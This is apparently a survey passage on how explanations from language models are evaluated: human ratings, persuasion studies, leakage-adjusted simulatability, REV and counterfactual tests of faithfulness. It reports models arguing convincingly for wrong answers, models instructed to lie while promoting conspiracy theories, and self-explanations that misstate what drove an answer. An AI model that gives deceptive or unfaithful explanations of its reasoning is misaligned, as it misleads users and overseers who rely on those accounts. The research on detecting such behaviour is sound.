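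One question asks what applying for a job results in, and the gold answer is "being employed". The ECQA annotator wrote that an application leads to an interview, which leads to employment, and added that applying "may not result in the other options". GPT-3 wrote that applying for a job can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". Two of three workers preferred GPT-3's version, though it adds almost nothing to the question and answer, while the ECQA annotator at least mentioned the interview. But the annotator's remark about the other options is useless to readers who can't see them, and adds little even for those who can.

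Across all the explanations, grammar correlated most strongly with acceptability, at 0.31. The correlation was 0.22 for support for the answer, 0.17 for factual accuracy and 0.05 for new information. None of these correlations is strong, and grammatical explanations were probably written more carefully in other ways too. Even so, new information was almost unrelated to acceptability, although it is what someone who doesn't understand the answer needs most.

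The filter's results are further evidence that surface features matter. For CommonsenseQA, a version given the question, answer and explanation picked an explanation acceptable to all three workers 59.9% of the time. A version given only the explanation did so 47.3% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a random choice. More than half of the filter's advantage over chance could therefore be achieved without the question or answer.

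Workers also disagreed about individual explanations. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.04 for the acceptability of ECQA's explanations and 0.05 when workers compared ECQA with GPT-3's filtered explanations. The 70% preference for GPT-3 in that comparison shows a tendency across many judgments, but a single worker's choice is weak evidence of which explanation is better.

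In all these studies, GPT-3 received the gold answer and had to explain it, which matters for faithfulness because GPT-3 often would have chosen a different answer. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked it to answer the same questions itself, it chose the gold answer for only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI pairs. On CommonsenseQA, its explanations had an average acceptability of 0.5 whether or not it had chosen the answer being explained. On SNLI, the average was slightly higher for answers it had not chosen.

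As expected, workers found GPT-3's explanations on CommonsenseQA more factual and more supportive of the answer when GPT-3 had chosen that answer. But their overall approval did not indicate whether the model would have given the answer. An explanation cannot give the model's reasons for choosing an answer that it rejects. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that such explanations were not faithful enough for real use.

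### Arguments for wrong answers

If a model can explain a right answer that it wouldn't have chosen, it may also be able to explain a wrong one. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) tested this on ECQA questions and SNLI sentence pairs, using the labels but not the human explanations. For each of 500 ECQA questions, they selected a "second-best" answer, which they considered only slightly worse than the gold answer, and told a language model to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct.

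For example, one question is what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5's explanation for "trouble", which is not the gold answer, was that governments face many conflicts and challenges. The SNLI example is more clearly wrong. The premise describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the hypothesis is that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. GPT-4's explanation for the label "neutral" was that the hypothesis leaves out the boys' clothes and the path. Camburu and colleagues designed e-SNLI's highlighting rule for neutral pairs to prevent human workers from making the same mistake.

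Crowdworkers rated how convincing they found each second-best ECQA answer, before and after they read the explanation. They could choose 1, 3 or 5.

| Writer of the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| **Claude** | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was sizable. The three models can't be compared with confidence, because the "before" ratings differ by up to 0.78, more than any of the increases, even though workers had not yet seen an explanation. This suggests that the groups of workers used the scale differently. GPT-4's ratings also started low, which left more room for them to rise. And because no group rated the answers twice without seeing an explanation in between, some of the change could come from asking twice.

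These answers also may not have been clearly wrong. Workers gave two of the three sets an average above 3.6 before reading any argument, and CommonsenseQA questions often have more than one defensible answer. A reader who comes to see some merit in "trouble" has not necessarily been fooled. The study shows more clearly that a language model can argue fluently for an answer that a dataset marks as wrong, and that readers find little to object to in the argument. GPT-4's arguments received 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.68 for factual correctness.

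True statements can support a wrong answer, which helps explain the high score for correctness. Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasive strategies in the explanations. It found selective evidence in 67% to 79% of the ECQA explanations, depending on the model, and a reframing of the question in more than 90% of the SNLI explanations. The pebble explanation reframes the question by treating the task as a test of whether the hypothesis is a complete summary, although everything it says about the boys' clothes is true. The percentages are only a rough guide because they are a language model's judgments.

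### Effects on people's decisions

Ajwani and colleagues measured how convincing people found an answer, but not what they did as a result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether claims were true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool others. Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from retrieved Wikipedia passages and included in each one its verdict on the claim, which was right for 78% of the claims.

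Explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. Reading the passages themselves gave about the same accuracy (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. These averages combine very different results for the claims that GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
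| **Claim only** | 61% | 49% |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 79% | 54% |
| **GPT-3.5's explanation** | 87% | 35% |
| **Passages and explanation** | 87% | 43% |
| **Explanations for both sides** | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Many participants said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not notice a difference. The 35% figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 70 judgments, but the fall from 49% is hard to dismiss.

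People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. One true claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City. A participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, so readers would lose their best clue when it was wrong.

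Showing participants arguments for both sides removed most of the harm but also much of the benefit. They had to weigh two arguments, and GPT-3.5 could invent facts for the weaker side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. GPT-3.5 repeated that he was third in the supporting argument but wrote that he was fifth in the opposing one, and a reader with no other source could not tell which was correct.

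Each explanation in this study came with a verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone, so people may have followed the verdict and paid little attention to the reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of responses from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it had an explanation and whether it had links to sources. They prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, so the texts were realistic.

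Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also raised people's confidence and their ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer. This is good evidence that the reasons have an effect separate from the answer's. Sources increased reliance on correct answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when it had no explanation. This result is tentative because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency.

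Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured how often a model's explanations help people answer questions. They used StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rather than natural language inference or CommonsenseQA, because people were already better than models at those two and had little to learn. Five workers answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers called the explanation useful if the majority went from a wrong answer to the right one, and not useful if the majority's second answer was wrong. If the majority was right both times, they could not tell whether the explanation was useful.

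On StrategyQA, 20.3% of GPT-3's explanations were useful, meaning that people corrected a wrong answer after reading them. Another 25.8% were not useful, and 53.9% accompanied questions that people got right both before and after reading the explanation. The 20.3% figure understates how much the explanations helped, because it counts questions where people had no mistake to correct. Without those questions, the useful share is 44%, so people corrected at least 44% of their initial mistakes. The same calculation gives at least 23% on OpenBookQA. The "not useful" group combines people who stayed wrong with people whom the explanation misled, so the results do not show how common misleading explanations were.

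The examples show that good outcomes and good explanations are only loosely related. One question is whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the answer is yes. One model's explanation was that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. People who read this changed their answer to the right one, although the movement actually began in the twentieth century, more than 200 years after the date given. Another question is whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The explanation was that Atkins had recorded with him and was known as a good friend. Atkins is the rapper Ja Rule, with whom 50 Cent had a long public feud, but readers who didn't already know this couldn't spot the error.

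Joshi and colleagues also examined which properties of an explanation were associated with its usefulness. Support for the model's answer was not an important one, because an explanation that supports a wrong answer can lead the reader to that answer. Narang and colleagues, however, asked their raters to judge whether an explanation supported the model's answer.

In a more recent study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and across several frontier models the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose model argued for the conspiracy rated the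 model as more informative and more collaborative than people in the other group did, and they reported greater trust in AI.

These were conversations, in which a model can respond to each objection, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about a one-sentence explanation of a commonsense question. More encouragingly, arguments against a conspiracy produced more large changes of belief than arguments for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for one. But the group that heard the case for a conspiracy did not give the lower ratings we would expect if readers' ratings tracked the truth of what they read.

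### Why a high rating fits all four cases

Raters can give an explanation a high rating whether the model's answer is right or wrong, and whether or not the explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose a model answers the question about the result of applying for a job, where "anxiety and fear" is the first option and the gold answer, "being employed", is the last. The table gives two imaginary explanations and, for each, two ways the model might have reached its answer.

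| Answer | Explanation shown to the rater | If the explanation is faithful | If the explanation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: "being employed"** | Employers hire from among the people who apply. | The model connected applying with being hired. | The model tends to pick the last option. |
| **Wrong: "anxiety and fear"** | Applicants worry that the employer will reject them. | The model connected applying with worry. | The model tends to pick the first option. |

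Within each row, the rater sees the same question, answer and explanation in both cases, so even a careful expert's rating can't depend on whether the explanation is faithful. More raters, a finer scale or better instructions would make the rating more reliable but wouldn't add information about the model.

Whether an explanation for a wrong answer can earn a high rating depends on the study's design. Hase and colleagues told workers that an explanation could be good even if they would have chosen a different answer. Narang and colleagues asked only whether the explanation supported the label. Under either instruction, the sentence about worried applicants deserves a good score. Raters who don't know the right answer may also rate it highly because they believe it, as many of Si and colleagues' participants did.

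Researchers can exclude the bottom row by having people rate only explanations of correct answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the gold answer and told workers to pretend it was right even if they disagreed. The researchers did this because they had found it hard, in pilot studies, to avoid bias against an explanation when they disagreed with the answer. But this control doesn't affect the difference between the two columns, and it makes faithfulness impossible to assess because the model didn't produce the answer it explains.

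Experiments that measure people's decisions can show whether an explanation misled them, but not whether it was faithful to the model's reasoning. Si and colleagues knew which claims were true, so they could tell when an explanation had led people to a false conclusion. They could not tell whether GPT-3.5 had reached its verdict for the reasons it gave, and the participants' accuracy would have been the same either way. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer can mislead a reader about the world as badly as an unfaithful one.

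### Explanations for teaching

There is a good case that much of this doesn't matter, because people often ask for an explanation to understand why an answer is right, not how the model found it. A proof in a geometry textbook is no worse if its author first learned the theorem by heart. Kim and colleagues define an explanation this way, as an account of why the answer is correct and not necessarily of why the model gave it, and they note that people ordinarily use the word in this sense. ECQA's annotators also explained why answers were correct, without reference to any model.

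When an explanation is meant to help people understand an answer, plausibility and correctness are the right standards, not faithfulness to how the model reached it. If a model clearly and accurately explains why a hypothesis contradicts a premise, it would be a mistake to reject the explanation because the model used a shortcut to pick the label. Human-written explanations are also a sensible source of examples for a model that has to explain things to people.

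However, someone who knows the subject must check the facts separately, or a reliable source must confirm them, because readers who need teaching are the least able to spot a false statement. The explanation about Al Capone would pass any test based only on readers' final answers. An explanation should also teach readers something they can use again. Acceptability ratings hardly measure this, since their correlation with new information is near zero.

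Joshi and colleagues tested this by giving people new questions related to the original one. For example, one StrategyQA question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and its reference explanation gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. A reader who understands this can also say whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Explanations that helped people with the original question also helped them with related ones, while unhelpful explanations sometimes led them to wrong answers. This kind of test is a much better way to evaluate explanations meant for teaching than asking readers whether they approve of them.

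The comparison with a textbook fails when readers use an explanation to decide how far to trust the model. Someone who reads that employers hire from among applicants may conclude that the model understands how people find work, and rely on it for other questions about jobs. If the model had only picked the last option, that trust would be misplaced even though the answer was right and the explanation was true, because putting a different option last would have changed the answer.

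## Tests of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the answer

In a prediction test, an observer (a person or another model) reads an explanation and predicts an answer, and researchers count how often the prediction is right. This requires the observer to use the explanation, whereas a rating records whether a reader approves of it.

If the observer has to predict the gold label, a high score means that the explanation reveals the correct answer. The score shows that the explanation helps the observer anticipate the model only if the observer has to predict the model's own output, right or wrong. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "indigestion" and explains that greasy food upsets the stomach. An observer who then predicts "indigestion" is right about the model's output but wrong about the gold label. Researchers have used the word "simulatability" for both tests.

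### How much the human explanations give away

Camburu and colleagues predicted labels from e-SNLI explanations alone with 96.83% accuracy, which shows that the explanations usually reveal the label. Rajani and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CoS-E v1.0, training the language model BERT on the answer choices with different combinations of the question, the annotators' highlights and their explanations.

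| What BERT read besides the choices | Accuracy on the gold answer |
|---|---|
| **Question** | 63.8% |
| **Highlighted words** | 53.0% |
| **Question and highlighted words** | 70.0% |
| **Explanation** | 84.5% |
| **Question and explanation** | 89.8% |

BERT did much better with the explanation alone than with the question alone. The annotators had seen the gold answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it, which makes this result less surprising. Rajani and colleagues also tested BERT with only the explanations that share no word with any of the choices, about 23% of the total. Given the question and these explanations, BERT reached 67.6% accuracy, less than four points above its result with the question alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from mentioning the choices, although BERT also had far fewer explanations to learn from.

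Whether an explanation leaks the label depends partly on who reads it. People did much worse than BERT. Mechanical Turk workers who saw the explanation and the choices, but not the question, picked the gold answer 52% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. BERT had learned from thousands of explanations how the annotators wrote about right and wrong choices, while the workers had no such practice. Some workers may also have been careless, since they could often have found the answer by picking the choice that the explanation mentions.

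Workers also read explanations written by Rajani and colleagues' own model and guessed the model's answer correctly 42% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 52% for human explanations, which measures how well they reveal the gold answer rather than a model's output.

### Is the explanation enough by itself?

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared predictions from the human explanation alone with predictions from the input and explanation together. They trained a separate copy of T5, a text-to-text language model, for each condition. All figures are percentages of gold labels predicted correctly.

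| Dataset | Input alone | Explanation alone | Input and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e-SNLI** | 90.95 | 97.67 | 98.72 |
| **CoS-E v1.0** | 69.16 | 84.84 | 90.42 |
| **CoS-E v1.11** | 61.75 | 68.63 | 80.84 |

Adding the sentence pair to an e-SNLI explanation improves accuracy by about one point, probably because workers had to write explanations that made sense without the pair. Adding the question to a CoS-E v1.11 explanation improves accuracy by 12 points. Many of those explanations are fragments that mean little without the question, such as a stray sentence about rivers and valleys, so a reader couldn't use them alone to choose an answer.

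These results matter for explain-then-predict pipelines, in which the second model sees only the explanation and must base its answer on it. Some researchers call such pipelines faithful by construction for this reason, but they work well only if the explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains everything needed to reach the answer. In the hamburger example, the second model would not know the question. It would have to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" after reading only that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

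The first model in a pipeline must write an explanation before an answer has been chosen, so it has to choose one implicitly, without any training on labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that their pipeline was less accurate than a self-rationalising model half its size. The gap was small on e-SNLI (89.11% against 90.81%) but large on CoS-E v1.0 (53.47% against 64.84%) and v1.11 (45.45% against 55.61%). Poor explanations from the first model caused much of the loss. On v1.0, the second model's accuracy was 84.84% with human explanations and 53.47% with generated ones.

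Even an accurate pipeline is faithful only in a limited sense. The first model could predict "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "empty-handed", then write a sentence about holding a stick. The second model would recognise the wording of a contradiction and output that label. The explanation would have caused the final answer, but the stated reason would not have influenced the first model's prediction. Rajani and colleagues let their second model read the question as well, which makes up for missing information but also allows the model to answer without using the explanation. This probably happened with the spare linens, where the explanation supported one answer and the model selected another.

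Wiegreffe and colleagues also scored explanations by how much they raised an observer's accuracy in predicting the gold label, compared with the input alone. Human explanations raised it by 7.77 points on e-SNLI, 21.26 on CoS-E v1.0 and 19.09 on v1.11. The self-rationalising model's explanations lowered it by 0.86, 6.21 and 6.06 points. If a model gives a wrong answer and explains it well, its explanation will lead the observer away from the gold label, so a negative score doesn't show that the explanation misrepresents the model. They acknowledge that a low score could reflect either poor explanations or wrong answers. They used gold labels because their later robustness tests disturbed the model so severely that its outputs were often unusable.

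### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues wanted to measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, without rewarding it simply for giving the output away. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), requires three predictions of the output for each item *i*:

- *a*ᵢ is 1 if the observer is right after seeing the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
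- *b*ᵢ is 1 if the observer is right after seeing only the input, and 0 otherwise.
- *k*ᵢ is 1 if the observer is right after seeing only the explanation, and 0 otherwise.

The explanation's effect on an item is *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. This is 1 if the explanation corrects a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if it makes no difference. An explanation counts as leaking if *k*ᵢ = 1. With *n*₁ leaking items and *n*₀ non-leaking ones, the measure averages the effect within each group and then takes the mean of the two averages:

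LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) × the sum of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over the leaking items

LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) × the sum of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over the non-leaking items

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose an observer predicts a model's output on ten items, eight of which have leaking explanations.

| Items | Number | Right with explanation | Right without | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaking** | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2/8, or +25 points |
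| **Not leaking** | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1/2, or −50 points |
| **All** | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1/10, or +10 points |

Raw accuracy rises by 10 points, from 70% to 80%, but LAS is ½ × (25 − 50), or −12.5 points, because the explanations raise accuracy by 25 points when they give away the output and lower it by 50 points when they don't.

Hase and colleagues gave leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight because an average over all items would mostly describe the leaking ones. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. In one non-leaking example, the question is when people buy more products and the answer is "economic boom", but the annotator wrote "being able to use", which is the text of a different choice. The observer was right without this explanation and wrong with it.

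The observer in these experiments was a T5 model with 220 million parameters, which Hase and colleagues trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. During training, they randomly hid either the input or the explanation. Without this step, the observer came to depend on the explanation and did badly when it was missing, which would have made explanations look more helpful than they were.

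### Results and the expert check

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four kinds of model. Some models generated an explanation without being given an answer, and others generated one to support a particular answer. In the best design, one model generated an explanation for every possible answer, and a second model used all of them to select an answer. The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the observer's raw accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

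| Source of the explanations | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: raw accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| **One model, explains without its answer** | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
| **One model, explains its answer** | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |
| **Two models, explanation first** | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
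| **Two models, an explanation for every answer** | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |

Raw accuracy and LAS can rank explanations very differently. On CommonsenseQA, the single model that explains its own answer has the highest raw accuracy, 92.31%, but its LAS is about zero. Its explanations make the output easy to guess but otherwise do little to help the observer.

The best model's scores are close to the human ones, and the intervals overlap on both datasets. In the human row, however, the observer predicts the gold labels that the annotators were explaining rather than a model's answers. Hase and colleagues conclude only that the two sets of explanations had a similar effect on the observer, not that the model explains itself as well as a person explains a label.

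Explanations written for a known answer also scored better than those written without one, which makes sense because the latter may argue for a different answer and mislead the observer. An explanation can therefore score well without coming from the reasoning behind the answer. A model that answers first and then writes an argument for that answer may do better on LAS than one that reasons in writing before it answers.

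Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped an observer without leaking the answer. In one case, this reduced leakage on CommonsenseQA from about 86% to 75%. Only one of the four changes in LAS from their more stable training method was statistically significant.

To check the T5 observer, three of the researchers predicted answers for 600 items from SNLI and CommonsenseQA, some paired with human explanations and others with explanations from the best model. For each item, one researcher saw only the input, another saw only the explanation and the third saw both, for a total of 1,800 predictions.

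Results from T5 and the researchers matched fairly well on which explanations leaked the answer (rank correlation 0.53), but less well on which explanations helped (0.29). Explanations helped T5 on 159 items, but helped the researchers on only 50 of those. On another 104 of the 159, the explanation made no difference to the researchers, often because they could already predict the answer from the input. T5's scores are therefore a weak guide to whether a particular explanation would help a person, although averages over many items may be more reliable.

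LAS also gives the non-leaking group half the weight in the score, however small that group is. If 97% of e-SNLI explanations leak, only about 300 of the 9,824 test pairs are in the non-leaking group, and each of them has about 32 times as much influence as a leaking pair. If the observer in the ten-item example had stayed right about one non-leaking item when given the explanation, raw accuracy would have risen by another 10 points, but LAS would have gone from −12.5 to +12.5.

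The results also vary between training runs. Over three runs, the LAS of human explanations on SNLI ranged from 1.68 to 5.34, and that of the lowest-scoring model ranged from −15.83 to −4.66. The results vary with the observer too. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, another language model, and kept the explanations and labels the same, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09 (± 2.69).

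### What should a restated answer score?

An explanation that only restates the answer lets an observer predict the output perfectly but gives no reason for it. LAS is designed to limit the credit such explanations receive, and later measures handle them differently.

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) evaluates measures of how consistent an explanation is with the model's answer. Contrary to LAS, it argues that a good measure should give its highest score to an explanation that consists only of the model's own label, because nothing can be more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. The measure should also respond to changes in an explanation's meaning but not its wording, and should not depend on the model's accuracy.

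They tested several observers by giving them the model's label as the explanation. The table shows how many points this added to the observer's accuracy in predicting the model's output.

| Observer | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained, then trained on gold labels** | −1.70 | 17.93 | 21.16 |
| **Pretrained, then trained on the model's outputs** | 9.10 | 18.60 | 22.17 |
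| **Trained only on the model's outputs** | 54.77 | 23.83 | 23.48 |

A pretrained observer can predict most e-SNLI outputs from the sentence pair alone, so even a perfect explanation can add little. An explanation can help more when the observer has no pretraining. Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of observer because it separates the explanation's contribution from what the observer already knows. Its scores also differed much less between items the model got right and items it got wrong.

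The drawback is that an observer without general knowledge of language will struggle to follow an argument. It can learn that the word "backpack" in an explanation goes with the answer "backpack", but it is unlikely to work out why a hiker would need one. Chan and colleagues' experiment with people shows this problem. To stop five annotators from using their knowledge of English, they replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The annotators gained more from seeing the model's label in this code than in plain English (71.6 points against 51.6), but they couldn't judge the reasoning in text they were unable to read.

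Chan and colleagues point out that their highest-scoring explanation, the bare label, gives very little information about anyone's reasoning. They conclude that researchers need to measure more than consistency.

*REV* (2022) gives a bare restatement no credit. It measures how much new information an explanation provides beyond a statement that simply combines the input and the label. Let *r* be the explanation, *b* the bare statement and *y* the label. The score for one item is the gain in the logarithm of the probability that a trained model assigns to the label:

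log *p*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *b*)

For the question about where adults use glue sticks, *b* might be "Adults use glue sticks in their offices." Suppose the model gives "office" a probability of 0.6 after reading this and 0.9 after also reading the explanation. The explanation then adds log₂(0.9/0.6), or about 0.58 bits. An accuracy test would show no gain, because the model would choose "office" either way. If the explanation only repeated *b*, the probability would stay about the same and the score would be close to zero.

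This score is closer than accuracy to what a reader wants from an explanation, and it addresses the fault that Sun and colleagues found in many CoS-E explanations. But it still depends on which model reads the explanation. If that model were perfect, it could recover the label from *b* with certainty, and no explanation could add anything. An explanation can also support a label with information that the explained model did not use.

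*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) introduced the TREU score, which measures how much human explanations help a model predict the correct answer when it reads them during training and testing. The paper compares five datasets and gets the same ranking from two kinds of model, with ECQA first and ComVE last. Both versions of CoS-E score well below ECQA but above zero, so explanations that people consider poor can still help a model.

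TREU concerns the gold label, and it ranks the datasets rather than any model's reasoning. ECQA has an advantage here because its paragraphs name the right choice and argue against the others. A model could benefit from seeing the right choice named even if it ignored the arguments, so a high score is weaker evidence of good reasons than the human comparisons of ECQA and CoS-E.

### Predicting answers to new questions

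Another way to deal with leakage is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different question. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, an observer would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation gives away the answer about eagles, but this doesn't affect a test about penguins. Chen and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability, where a counterfactual is a new input related to the original.

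In their procedure, a model first answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write related questions that the explanation might help answer. People read the original question, answer and explanation, and judge what answer to each new question would follow from them. Finally, the researchers ask the original model the new questions and compare its answers with what people expected.

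People can decide that the explanation implies no answer, in which case the researchers leave the new question out. If *C* is the set of remaining questions, then

precision = (number of questions in *C* where the model answers as expected) / (number of questions in *C*)

Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is higher when the questions in *C* are more varied. An explanation about all birds should apply to more varied questions than one about eagles. In their experiments, generality had almost no correlation with precision, so more general explanations were not reliably more or less accurate about the model.

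GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions from StrategyQA and the Stanford Human Preference dataset (SHP), where a model must choose which of two replies people preferred. The models explained each answer either before giving it (chain of thought) or afterwards. People predicted the models' answers for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 predicted them for SHP.

| Model and timing of the explanation | Precision on StrategyQA | Precision on SHP |
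|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, before the answer** | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| **GPT-3.5, after the answer** | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| **GPT-4, before the answer** | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| **GPT-4, after the answer** | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Each new question has two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4's explanations on StrategyQA led people to mispredict its answers at least about one time in six. Writing the explanation first made no clear difference, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to help because the answer then follows the explanation.

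How plausible readers found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision. Among explanations for the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012 (Pearson) and 0.021 (Spearman). The plausibility ratings were noisy, but different annotators' ratings correlated with each other far more strongly, at 0.388 and 0.376.

To check their test, Chen and colleagues took questions that models normally got right and made the models explain the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect an explanation that clearly doesn't fit the model's behaviour. It is less certain whether the test can detect subtler faults, because people agreed only moderately about what an explanation implied on StrategyQA (a kappa of 0.504) and agreed less on SHP (0.265).

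A more serious limitation is that precision has no baseline. Someone who knows a subject could often predict GPT-4's answers without any explanation, by working out the correct answers and assuming that GPT-4 would give them. A precision of 80% therefore doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. This problem grows as models become more accurate, because observers can predict more answers just by assuming that the model is right.

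### Tests on current models

More recent studies compare the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the comparison clearly. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer, *e* its explanation and *x*′ the new input. An observer *P* first predicts the model's new answer from *x*, *y* and *x*′, then predicts it again with *e* added:

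first prediction = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

second prediction = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

The observer knows the model's original answer both times, so an explanation that only restates it should add nothing. This removes most of the problem LAS was designed to solve, without dividing the items into groups. The paper uses the comparison to evaluate two kinds of explanation: the model's own account of its answer, and a description in words of which parts of the input influenced it.

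*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to both human observers and language models. It also gives a reason not to treat a gain near zero as proof that an explanation was uninformative. If the first prediction is already very accurate, the explanation can't improve it much.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help observers predict their behaviour on related inputs. In one experiment, the researchers changed up to five features of the original input and had four models predict what Qwen3-32B would do. Qwen3-32B's explanations helped steadily less as the new input differed more from the original. This would be expected if an explanation describes how the model handles similar inputs but not how it behaves in general.

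As a control, the same paper tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to compare how much an observer benefits from the model's own explanation and from one written by a different model. This control matters because any clear explanation might help an observer understand the subject and therefore predict a model that usually answers correctly. If the model's own explanation helps more, that is better evidence that it contains information about that model in particular.

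*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Before any special training, explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not improve observers' predictions. The study used open-ended prompts on which models had behaved unusually or made mistakes. Five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript with or without the model's explanation and predicted how changes to the prompt would affect the model's behaviour.

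The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. A strong observer can probably make reasonable predictions from the transcript alone, so a false explanation is more likely to make its predictions worse. The result shows that a test with one weak observer, such as the T5 model used for LAS, can give high scores to explanations that would mislead a stronger one.

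The two findings may be compatible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* changes a limited number of input features, and explanations help the observer most when the new input is close to the original. The open-ended prompts have no fixed list of features, and they involve mistakes and odd behaviour that an observer can't predict by assuming the model will answer sensibly. An accurate explanation would be most valuable in these cases, so success on ordinary classification tasks isn't enough to justify relying on models' explanations of their errors.

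### Why a correct prediction does not prove faithfulness

Having an observer predict the model's output is a better test of an explanation than having them predict the gold label, because the result depends on what the model does. But two different processes can produce the same outputs on every question in a test, and an explanation of one will help an observer predict the outputs of both.

Take again the imagined system that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "empty-handed" but explains that holding a stick means using one's hands. Suppose nine new premises describe people carrying umbrellas, buckets and other objects, and the hypothesis always says the person is empty-handed. An observer who believes the explanation will correctly predict the system's answer, "contradiction", every time. If a tenth premise says the person has nothing in either hand, the observer will expect a different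 label, but the system will still answer "contradiction".

The explanation's precision is 90%, higher than GPT-4's on StrategyQA, although the stated reason influenced none of the answers. Without the tenth question, its precision would have been 100%. The result depends on whether the new questions include cases where the stated reason and the real one lead to different answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which questions the language models wrote. A question writer who works from the explanation will naturally think of cases that involve the stated reason and may never think of the shortcut.

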